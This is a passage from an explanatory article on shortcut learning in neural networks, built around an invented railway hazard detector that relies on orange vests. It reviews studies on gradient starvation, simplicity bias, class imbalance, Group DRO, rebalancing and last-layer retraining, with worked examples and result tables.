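3. Ask a teacher, normally a human expert, for the correct label of the edited picture. If the person is still on the track, the teacher answers "hazard", which reveals that the classifier relied on the vest. If the edit removed the person, the teacher agrees that the picture is harmless, and the classifier was using the right feature.
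4. Add the edited pictures to the training set with the teacher's labels, and train the classifier further.

The edits reveal the spurious cue, so nobody has to know it in advance. This is a considerable advantage over methods that need a record of which pictures contain a vest.

Hackstein and Bender tried the method on Camelyon17 and on two sets of celebrity photographs, one labelled for smiling and one for gender, generating counterfactuals for 1,000 images each time. They compared it with training on balanced batches alone and with focal loss, a common technique for imbalanced data that gives more weight to examples the classifier gets badly wrong. These are the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), in percent, with 30 negatives per positive:

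| Task | Positives | Balanced batches | Focal loss | Counterfactual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| Smiling | 200 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Gender | 100 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Gender | 200 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Cancer | 100 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Cancer | 200 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

With 100 positives, the correction improved on balanced batches by 4.7 to 7.1 points. With 200, it added at most 1.4 points, and nothing on the cancer images. In the runs with 10 negatives per positive, the gains were 4.2 to 12.0 points at 100 positives and 0.9 to 3.7 at 200. One would expect the gains to shrink this way if having few positives creates accidental cues and the correction removes them, since more positives leave fewer cues to remove.

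The results could also have a less interesting explanation. A teacher classifier trained on plentiful, well-balanced data stood in for a human expert in the experiments. Its labels on up to 1,000 edited images added information that the original 100 positives could not supply, and extra information of any kind would help most where data are scarcest. Comparing the method with a classifier given the same number of ordinary images labelled by the same teacher would distinguish the two explanations. The F1 scores also don't measure reliance on the hospital cue, because Hackstein and Bender removed it from Camelyon17 for these runs.

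For the cancer images, adding 100 real positives raised the score from 86.8 to 91.5, the same gain as the correction produced. A railway that cannot obtain another 100 real accidents might still find the correction worthwhile if its image generator can change a victim's clothes while keeping the victim in the image.

### Attention maps of rare classes

Two studies from 2026 test for the same effect in long-tailed image collections, where nobody planted a cue. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100, a balanced collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and another on a long-tailed version of it. For each test image, they computed each network's class activation map for the correct class, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to that class's score. They then measured the cosine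 similarity between the two maps, which is 1 if both distribute the evidence over the image in the same proportions and 0 if they do not overlap.

The maps were very similar for head classes but much less similar for tail classes. Wan and colleagues interpret this drop as reliance on shortcuts. For speedboats, a tail class, the evidence shifts from the boat to the sea around it, while for the tench, a fish in a head class, it stays on the fish.

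They also found that a tail image's map for the most probable *head* class resembled the balanced network's map more closely than the map for its own class did. For each training image from a tail class, their repair therefore averages the maps for the three most probable head classes, giving more weight to maps whose evidence is smooth and concentrated. Training then penalises differences between the tail class's map and this average, and the penalty grows as the class gets rarer. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed collection of 1,000 classes, adding the repair to a strong existing method raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images from 36.3% to 39.6%. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, where the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, it raised tail accuracy by 2.3 to 3.9 points for the four methods with separate tail results.

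Some of the checks support their account. Replacing the averaged map with a fixed mask over the centre of the image made results worse, so the repair does more than point the network at the centre. The repair also helped tail images whose maps came from taxonomically unrelated head classes. These were about a third of the tail images in a collection of plant and animal photographs, and accuracy on them rose from 67.3% to 69.9%. But the gains are small compared with the gap that remains. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy after the repair was 66.3% for head classes, nearly 27 points higher than for tail classes.

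Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the attention maps are only a proxy for what the network relies on. The balanced network's map is not ground truth, and a tail class's map may differ from it because the network confuses similar classes or because training reached a different solution. The maps can also be too coarse to separate an object from its surroundings. A class that a network has learned badly for any reason will probably have an odd map, so low similarity does not establish a shortcut as the cause. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises a more general doubt about using explanations to find a cue that nobody already suspects. A map could highlight the victim at the crossing without showing whether the network used the body or the vest.

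*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) objects to the habit of dismissing every link between object and background as spurious, because context often helps recognition, although it concedes that background features fail on backgrounds that were rare or absent in training. At the crossing, a good hazard detector has to use the rails, even though they are background in one sense, because a person lying on them is in danger and a person lying on a nearby bench is not.

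### Measuring the background directly

In *OFBD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also compare networks trained on balanced and long-tailed CIFAR-100, but try to measure the background's influence more directly. They divide each image into object and background, then average the internal features that the background produces for each class. The distance between the two networks' averages was 0.79 for classes with more than 100 training images and 0.86 for classes with fewer than 20. The distance was larger for the rare classes, as they predicted, but the difference is small.

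Chen and colleagues' other measure uses gradients, which determine how training adjusts a network's internal numbers. They calculate what share of the gradient comes from the background and how far that share moves from its level early in training. In the long-tailed network, it rose by 0.4 for the common classes and 3.6 for the rare ones, apparently in percentage points, so training on rare classes drew increasingly on the background. Both measures rely on another network's attention maps to decide which parts of the image are background, so they have some of the same uncertainty as Wan and colleagues' test.

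The repair has two parts. The first keeps a region of the image that should contain the object and replaces the rest with part of another picture, so that rare objects appear against many backgrounds. A small selector network learns which region to keep, and receives a reward when the classifier still scores the object's label above the label of the picture that supplied the background. The second part gives less weight to places in the feature map whose statistics resemble background.

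Adding the repair to plain training, which does not correct for label imbalance, raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images from 9.14% to 23.93%. Methods that do correct for it started much higher and gained less. One rose from 33.07% to 40.34%, and the most recent from 34.91% to 37.29%. Both were more accurate on these rare classes before the repair than plain training was after it, so much of the plain network's weakness must have had causes that the repair does not address.

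The repair also improved accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points on balanced collections, where no class is rare, so part of its benefit is general. Another result suggests that removing the background is not the whole mechanism, because choosing the object's region more accurately helped little. Using an existing tool to outline objects gave an overall accuracy of 52.4%, against 52.2% for regions chosen at random, while the trained selector reached 54.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a region which preserves the object too completely leaves too little variation to learn from. Under more severe imbalance, when the largest class had 400 times as many images as the smallest, the repair raised accuracy on rare classes by 3.7 points but lowered it on common classes by the same amount.

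The best evidence that the repair reduces reliance on backgrounds comes from altered test images. When Chen and colleagues placed objects from ImageNet-LT on other pictures' backgrounds, the repair raised accuracy from 31.2% to 38.2%. Accuracy on the object alone rose from 40.2% to 42.0%, and accuracy on the background alone fell only from 20.2% to 18.9%. The network could still name the class from the background alone nearly as often as before, but misleading backgrounds caused fewer errors. Some of that gain may come from the repair's use of similar composites in training. The figures also combine common and rare classes, so they are not evidence that scarcity increased the reliance on backgrounds.

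### When only the label frequencies change

Wan and colleagues assume a pure label shift between training and testing, so if most speedboats in the world are at sea, most speedboats in the test set are too. A network that relies on the sea will usually classify them correctly. It will misclassify speedboats in harbours or on trailers, and objects of other classes that appear at sea.

Accuracy on such a test can therefore reveal coincidences in a small sample, because they will not recur in a fresh one. It is much less sensitive to a cue like the vest, which would also be on every hazard in the test set. The rare classes in long-tailed CIFAR-100 were made by discarding images from large classes, so the remaining images, unlike staged data, were not all taken in one place at one time. The benchmark may therefore understate the problem for hazards with a common origin.

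To separate the effect of scarcity from that of the cue's strength, researchers would need to vary the number of independent hazard occasions while holding fixed the share that include the cue, and then test on hazards without it. None of these studies reports such an experiment.

### Pretrained models

Chen and colleagues point out that scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, since some models learn well from very few examples. Wan and colleagues' results support this. The methods they trained from scratch on ImageNet-LT reached 30% to 36% accuracy on tail classes, while methods that started from CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, reached 69% to 73%. The gap between head and tail classes shrank from about 30 points or more to between 7 and 8. Pretraining made far more difference than either repair, although Wan and colleagues' method still added 1.6 to 2.4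 points when combined with it.

The coincidence formula suggests one reason, since it treats all 10,000 cues as equally plausible, as they might be for a network trained from scratch. A pretrained network already has features that respond to people, boats and fish, so a few examples may be enough to show which of these matters. But the tail classes of ImageNet-LT are rare only because researchers discarded most of their pictures. CLIP has presumably seen many speedboats, which are common on the internet, but people lying on railway tracks are rare there too.

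Pretraining can also introduce accidental cues. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped test images by background and recorded which classes CLIP predicted most often for each. On railway tracks, CLIP tended to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the picture showed something unrelated, probably because tracks and trains often appear together in its training data. A hazard detector with this bias could miss a person on the line. The classifiers in Hackstein and Bender's study had a more modest form of pretraining, on ImageNet photographs, and all of them still relied partly on the hospital's colours.

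Models designed to learn from a few examples can also pick up accidental cues from them. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) notes that such classifiers often rely on spurious attributes, and constructs tasks where this leads to poor results. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger language models did worse, found a similar problem in text. In one task, the model had to judge whether a bet had been wise, given its odds and its outcome. In the few worked examples in the prompt, every wise bet had also paid off. Smaller models answered roughly at random, while larger ones could follow the accidental pattern and gave consistently wrong answers when a wise bet lost.

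A pretrained model at the crossing would probably have separate features for people and for orange clothing before it was trained on any of the railway's pictures. Those features would make the person detector much easier to learn from 200 examples, but they would also make the vest detector easier to learn.

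## How training settles on the easier cue

A network can have features for both the person and the vest and still give nearly all the weight to the vest. Training changes the weights only while the classifier makes errors, and a cue that fits nearly every example soon leaves little error to correct.

### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose a classifier for the level crossing has only two inputs. The first is +1 if a person is on the track and −1 if not. The second is +3 if orange is visible on the rails and −3 if not. The vest gets the larger number on the assumption that a bright patch changes a network's internal numbers more than a human outline does. The classifier computes:

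score = (person weight × person input) + (vest weight × vest input)

probability of a hazard = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Training reduces the log loss (also called cross-entropy), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Each example's gradient, the change it makes to each weight, is proportional to the input multiplied by the error, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

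Both weights start at zero, so every picture gets a probability of 50%. In the railway's pictures, the vest always matches the label. The vest's input is three times as large as the person's, so its weight grows three times as fast, and its contribution to the score (weight times input) grows nine times as fast. When the classifier reaches 99% on a staged hazard, the score is 4.6, with 4.14 from the vest and 0.46 from the person. Without the vest in the data, the person would have had to contribute the full 4.6.

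By then the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each training step changes the weights a fiftieth as much as the first step did. Getting from 99% to 99.99% takes about 95 times as many steps as getting to 99%. More training would also lower the hazard probability for the man in the dark coat. At 99% on the staged hazards, his score is 0.46 − 4.14 = −3.68, which gives a probability of 2.5%. At 99.99%, both weights have doubled and his probability drops to 0.06%.

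*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a case where a frequent feature slowed the learning of a less frequent one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with log loss when the same examples contain two features of unequal strength. The proof covers a simplified, linear approximation of a network.

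The same paper tests a repair that penalises large scores instead of large weights, so that no single feature can push the score very far. On the celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. Another test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in most training images and contradicted it in most test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and the repair 68.4%, though with settings tuned on the test data. The repaired network had still learned the colour. On images with the digits removed and only the colours left, its accuracy was as low as the ordinary network's. It did better on the full images because it had learned the shapes as well.

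The coloured digits are weaker evidence of starvation than they look, because any method that maximises training accuracy would use the colour. A quarter of the dataset's labels were flipped at random, so in training shape was right 75% of the time and colour about 85%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which some reliance on a spurious feature can improve results on ordinary test data. That trade-off does not arise at the crossing, where the person alone determines the label.

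### What makes a cue easier

In the example, the vest was easier to learn because its number was larger. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a classifier can use it to separate the labels with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find classifiers that use the simplest features.

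In one experiment, researchers stacked pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four types of network reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images did not change their accuracy, but shuffling the digits lowered it to chance. The vehicles were also a useful cue, since one of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on them alone.

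A second experiment used artificial data in which one simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time and several complex features could predict it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. When that feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached 100%. So networks can favor a simpler feature over more accurate ones, at least in data designed to test this. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

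If training favours the easier cue, a spurious cue that is harder than the core feature should do no damage. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by stacking two images. The lower image, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the upper one was a spurious cue that matched the label perfectly in training. They measured an image's difficulty by how many layers of a network it takes for its classification to settle. When the upper image was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, the network was 99.0% accurate on the clothing alone. When it was a handwritten digit, which is easier, accuracy on the clothing alone was 50.8%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary test images was above 99% in both cases.

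Which cue is easier also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position indicates the label. The patch misleads a standard network but not one designed to ignore position. A vest may therefore not be easier to learn than a person for every classifier, and the railway would have to test its own.

### How exceptions get memorised

Now suppose the railway adds pictures of people without vests and vests without people, so that the vest matches the label in only 90% of pictures. Early in training the classifier gets these exceptions wrong with growing confidence, so their errors approach 1 while the errors on the other pictures shrink. Eventually the exceptions, though outnumbered nine to one, lower the vest weight as much as the other pictures raise it. The vest's contribution then settles at half the natural logarithm of 9, or about 1.1. The person's contribution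 keeps growing because every picture raises it, and once it passes 1.1 the classifier gets the exceptions right.

A two-input classifier therefore recovers if it has exceptions to learn from. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start with tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the spurious cue is sometimes wrong. Classifiers still rely on the cue in such tasks, and neither simplicity bias nor a weak core feature explains why.

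Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the data, statistical skew and geometric skew. Statistical skew means that examples matching the cue outnumber the exceptions. As a result, training raises the cue's weight early and takes a very long time to make its influence negligible. In the example, the vest's contribution never falls below 1.1, and it matters less over time only because the person's contribution grows, ever more slowly. Geometric skew means that a classifier needs larger weights to separate many varied examples by the core feature than to separate a few. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the cue for the majority and fitting only the exceptions another way. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the cue in these tasks if neither skew is present.

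When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, training with log loss moves it towards the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Suppose each exception also has a private detail, such as an odd pattern of gravel, that no other picture shares. Its input is 10, since a large network can combine many small details into one strong signal. A classifier that uses only the person needs a weight of 1, which carries a penalty of 1² = 1. A classifier that uses the vest needs a weight of 1/3, which carries a penalty of about 0.11. It must also correct each exception through the private detail, which takes a weight of 0.2 and adds a penalty of 0.04. With one exception the total is 0.15, far below 1. The solution with the lowest total penalty mixes the two approaches.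 With 22 or fewer exceptions, it relies more on the vest than on the person and gets new exceptions wrong, but from 23 onwards it relies more on the person.

Memorising in this way gives perfect accuracy on the training set but is useless for any new person without a vest. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern as they increased the size of image classifiers. They gave examples from rare groups extra weight in training, because without it models of every size did badly on the worst group. On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but got over 60% of the worst group wrong in testing. On the waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, compared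 with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit every training example. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

The small models couldn't memorise the exceptions, so they could reduce the heavily weighted errors only by learning something that applied to new cases. Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this. Larger models did worse on the worst group only if most examples matched the cue and the cue was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, or the cue was uninformative, larger models did better.

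Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that size is not the underlying cause. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each, too few inputs to memorise arbitrary labels for every example. One input predicted the label perfectly. Another was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was close to zero, but accuracy was below 40% on test data where the large input was usually wrong. The classifier had used the large input to fit the training examples where that input matched the label, and the noise to fit the rest.

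The two results conflict less than they seem to from their titles. The classifier had only about 100 exceptions to memorise, and 298 noise inputs were enough for that. Puli and colleagues' theorem also requires the number of inputs to exceed the number of exceptions by a sufficient factor. The outcome may depend on a model's size relative to the number of exceptions, and a rare hazard has very few exceptions.

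Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the training objective because the best possible classifier for their training data uses only the perfect input. They prove that, in their linear task, training leads to that classifier if it instead aims to give every example the same score on the correct side. Loss functions that encourage equal scores also reduced shortcut learning in their image and text experiments. But this works because the shortcut can't give equal scores when there are exceptions to it. At the crossing, a vest detector would give every staged hazard the same score, so the data are also part of the cause there.

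### What a rare label does early in training

These accounts concern how often a cue matches the label. Label imbalance has a separate effect at the start of training. The railway has 20,000 harmless pictures and 200 hazards. While the classifier still gives every picture a 50% hazard probability, the harmless pictures push the overall score down 100 times as hard as the hazards push it up. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to give every picture a hazard probability of about 1%, whatever it shows. The pushes then cancel, because 20,000 small errors add up to the same total as 200 errors close to 1.

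*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) derives this stage exactly for simple linear networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) calls the resulting fall in accuracy on the rare label the "minority initial drop" and finds that imbalance slows learning overall. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on many datasets, in which recall on the rare label typically fell to 0% before recovering. The effect was small on a few datasets, which fits the older view that imbalance does little harm when the labels are well separated. One dataset that did badly had 7 rare examples among 281.

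A developer who stopped training during this stage would have a classifier that never raised an alarm. None of the three studies measured whether networks that recover do so by learning a shortcut. A shortcut seems likely at the crossing, since an orange vest would separate the hazards from the harmless pictures sooner than a human shape would, but the drop in recall is not itself evidence of a shortcut.

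### When a stronger cue led to the right rule

The example and the studies of memorisation suggest that a more reliable cue makes shortcut learning worse. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found the reverse in some small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network had to tell whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even.

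Chou and Hoang varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the shortcut gave the correct answer. They then tested on 2,048 lists where it was always wrong, and counted a run as a success if it got all of them right at any check during 15,000 passes through the training data. They also varied the number of layers and of attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which numbers to read. These are the successes out of 30 runs:

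| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The one-layer, one-head networks behaved as the earlier accounts predict. At 90%, they got nearly everything right when the shortcut worked and nearly everything wrong when it didn't, and stayed that way. The two-layer networks began the same way, but many of them later learned the sum while remaining accurate on the other lists.

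Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut handles the matching examples, those examples produce almost no gradient, while the exceptions still produce large ones. A network with a second layer has the capacity to learn the sum in response. Consistent with this explanation, attention at 90% first concentrated on the largest number and, in successful runs, later moved away.

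The gradient measurements are less persuasive. At 90%, an average exception produced 8.8 times as much gradient as an average matching example in the one-layer, one-head networks, and 16.8 times as much in the two-layer, two-head ones. But a ratio of about nine is expected whenever training has stalled, because each exception has to balance nine matching examples. The one-layer networks had this ratio and never recovered. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not intervene on the gradients.

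The networks that failed in the 50% column never learned the sum. They did not fail by relying on the shortcut, because with two possible answers, a shortcut that is right half the time contains no information. The shortcut may have helped at 90% because checking whether the largest number is odd is one step in working out whether the sum is odd. An orange vest differs in this respect, because recognising one is not a step towards recognising a person.

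Further experiments narrow the result:

- With the first number in the list as the shortcut instead of the largest, the two-layer, two-head networks again rose from 0 to 23 successes.
- When the task was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, chance agreement was about 33%. With the first number as the shortcut, these networks succeeded in 28 runs at 15% agreement, 1 or fewer at 33%, and 27 at 50%, so a cue that was usually wrong helped as much as one that was right more often than chance.
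- With the largest number as the shortcut in that task, the advantage of the second layer disappeared. One-layer, one-head networks succeeded in 15 runs at 50% agreement, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 8 at any setting.
- With smaller numbers, from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all 10 runs even at 50%.
- A stronger penalty on large weights left 21 successes out of 30 at 90% in the original task, but 15 of those runs soon went back to the shortcut.

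Chou and Hoang varied how often a cue matched the label, but odd and even sums are about equally common, so their experiment had no rare class. Even when the cue matched 90% of the labels, the training set held about 1,600 exceptions, which may have been too many for such small networks to memorise. The railway's training set has no exceptions, so saturation cannot amplify their gradient. The experiment is still a useful warning that the effect of a cue can change direction with the network and the task, and that making a cue uninformative does not guarantee that a network learns the intended rule.

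### Learning what each label looks like

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns the probability of an image given each label, then uses Bayes' theorem to choose a label. It has to model everything in the hazard pictures, including the person, whereas a discriminative classifier can stop learning once the vest separates the labels.

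Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested the idea on five standard benchmarks. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The classifier adds random noise to the image many times over, tries to remove it under each label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. For text they used a small language model and chose the label under which the text was most probable. The comparison included ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts or imbalance. The first three columns show accuracy, in percent, on the worst group or on data from a new source, and the last two show accuracy on ordinary test data:

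| Benchmark | Ordinary, shifted | Best counter-method, shifted | Generative, shifted | Ordinary, unshifted | Generative, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| Celebrity hair colour | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Cancer, new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Satellite images | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| Toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

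The generative classifier did best under shift on all five benchmarks, although its lead on hair colour was only half a point. On the comments, it improved under shift but lost nearly 11 points on ordinary test data. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep the comparison fair, which probably explains why ordinary training reached only 32.2% on the waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the 2019 study that introduced them. The results therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain over a pretrained classifier.

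They also checked why the method worked. On the comments, the discriminative model's gradient from examples whose labels matched the cue quickly vanished, as gradient starvation predicts, while the generative model's gradient grew slightly. Learning about the input in general was not enough, because a discriminative model trained to predict both the label and the text, without conditioning the text on the label, reached a worst-group accuracy of only about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative version of the same network. Making the discriminative image classifiers larger did not help either.

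Li and colleagues found the limits of generative classifiers in a simulation with one core feature, one spurious cue and many noise inputs. When the core feature varied little between examples, a simple generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious cue after as few as 16 examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. Real hazards vary widely; for example, a person on the track may be lying, crouching or half hidden. Diffusion classifiers are also slow because they process each image many times for every label, and Li and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding to be practical at present.

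At the crossing, a generative classifier would have learned that hazard pictures contain a person and an orange vest, and that harmless pictures contain neither. A man in a dark coat fits neither description. The classifier would raise the alarm only if it rated a missing vest in a hazard picture as less unusual than a person in a harmless one, and training on 200 staged pictures doesn't guarantee that.

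## What rebalancing and added data can repair

Developers who suspect a shortcut can change how much each training picture counts, retrain part of the classifier, or obtain different pictures. Most of these repairs depend on pictures in which the cue fails, such as one of a victim without a vest, and the invented railway has no such pictures.

### Giving the labels equal weight

Class balancing gives every label the same influence on training. Developers can discard examples of the common label, show examples of the rare label more often (upsampling), or multiply the loss on rare-label examples by the ratio of common to rare examples (upweighting). None of these methods requires a record of which shortcut cues appear in each example.

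Suppose the railway had only ten hazard pictures, all with an orange vest, and 1,000 harmless pictures without one. Upweighting multiplies the influence of each hazard by 100:

share of hazards with a vest, before = 10 ÷ 10 = 100%

share of hazards with a vest, after = (10 × 100) ÷ (10 × 100) = 100%

With upweighting, each hazard changes both weights in the two-input classifier 100 times as much, but the vest's weight still grows three times as fast as the person's, so the classifier is no better at detecting the man in the dark coat. Upweighting only removes the early tendency to score every picture as harmless.

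If one of the ten victims wore a dark coat instead of a vest, class weights would still give the nine vest pictures a total weight of 900 and the coat picture 100. Weighting by group would give the coat picture 500 and each of the other nine about 56, so half of the hazard weight would come from a victim without a vest. But a large network can memorise that single picture by the pattern of the gravel.

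In large networks, class weights can also lose their effect. In the experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights from 1:256 to 256:1 changed the classifier early in training, but most had no discernible effect after enough training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses this fading mathematically for networks that can separate the training data. Such a network approaches the max-margin solution, which is the same whatever the class weights. Penalizing large network weights restores some of the effect, but how much depends partly on the strength of the penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes the same fading with images of cats and dogs.

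Upsampling and upweighting can be worse than not rebalancing at all, as LaBonte and colleagues found when worst-group accuracy collapsed. They propose mixture balancing, which discards some examples of the common label and then upsamples the rare one, so that each rare example repeats less often. It beat upsampling, upweighting and discarding alone on the waterbird images and on online comments. On the celebrity photographs it reduced the collapse, but discarding alone did better. In these datasets the common label outnumbers the rare one by at most 8 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 at the railway.

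Recording the cues does not prevent the collapse. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), upsampling or upweighting whole groups also made worst-group accuracy drop sharply on the photographs and the comments. The results qualify the earlier finding that larger networks rely more on shortcuts. With mixture balancing, enlarging a pretrained network from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters raised worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds from 69.2% to 81.1%, whereas enlarging a network without balancing could lower it by more than 10%.

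### Giving the groups equal weight

Subsampling by group discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. The cue then carries no information about the label, so the network can no longer fit most of the data by relying on it. Sagawa and colleagues found that this reversed the effect of model size. On the celebrity photographs, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, about 10 points lower than the small network trained with group weights. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that simple balancing rivals more complex methods, and questions the habit of just collecting more data. More data from the same source would mostly add examples in which the cue matches the label.

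The method needs a record of the label and the cue for every training picture. It cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so an empty group would leave no data at all. If the railway had ten pictures of victims without vests and at least ten in each of the other three groups, it would keep 40 of its more than 20,000 pictures.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, keeps all the data and changes the objective instead. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in the study that created the waterbirds. If θ stands for the classifier's weights and n_g for the number of training examples in group g, the objective is:

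minimise over θ: the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

L_g(θ) = (sum of the losses on group g) ÷ n_g

Suppose the railway adds one picture of a victim in a dark coat, and the classifier gives it a hazard probability of 2.5%, a loss of 3.7. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over more than 20,000 pictures, so this one adds less than 0.0002 to the objective. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss of any group. Here that is the coat group's 3.7, so training concentrates on that picture until another group has a higher average loss.

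A network large enough to memorise the training set can bring every group's loss close to zero, which leaves little for Group DRO to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to add a stronger penalty on large weights or stop training early. With these precautions, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on three tasks. A group without training examples has no loss, so Group DRO can't improve detection of victims without vests if the railway has no pictures of them.

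Group DRO can also fail badly on harder data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests it on synthetic images of four vehicle types in four kinds of surroundings. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% and its overall accuracy was 36.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Developers can also retrain only the final layer on held-out examples. The best-known version, deep feature reweighting, uses a held-out set with an equal number of examples from each group, so developers have to record the cue only for that set.

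Last-layer retraining has sometimes helped unexpectedly, even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. To find out why, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave substantial gains only when the held-out set was the better balanced of the two. On sentence pairs, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

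Hill and colleagues explain the earlier successes in the same way. One method had started from a network that upsampling had already damaged, which left more room for improvement, and on the waterbirds it had used validation data with better-balanced groups. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ at 4, an example with p = 0.02 counts about 47 times as much as one with p = 0.98. This emphasises exceptions without anyone marking them. It would change little at the crossing, because the vest detector gets every held-out hazard right.

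Retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the rest of the network lacks. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) compared it with retraining the whole network on edited images that varied the cues. With a pretrained network and real photographs of birds, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from full retraining. With a network trained from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs, retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, while full retraining gave 71.3%.

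### Finding the groups automatically

Several methods try to infer the groups instead of asking people to record them. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a classifier briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them more weight in a second round. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that such methods still need group labels in the validation data to specify which cue to correct. The 2026 comparison *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* likewise includes only one correction method that needs no group labels, the counterfactual distillation that Hackstein and Bender used.

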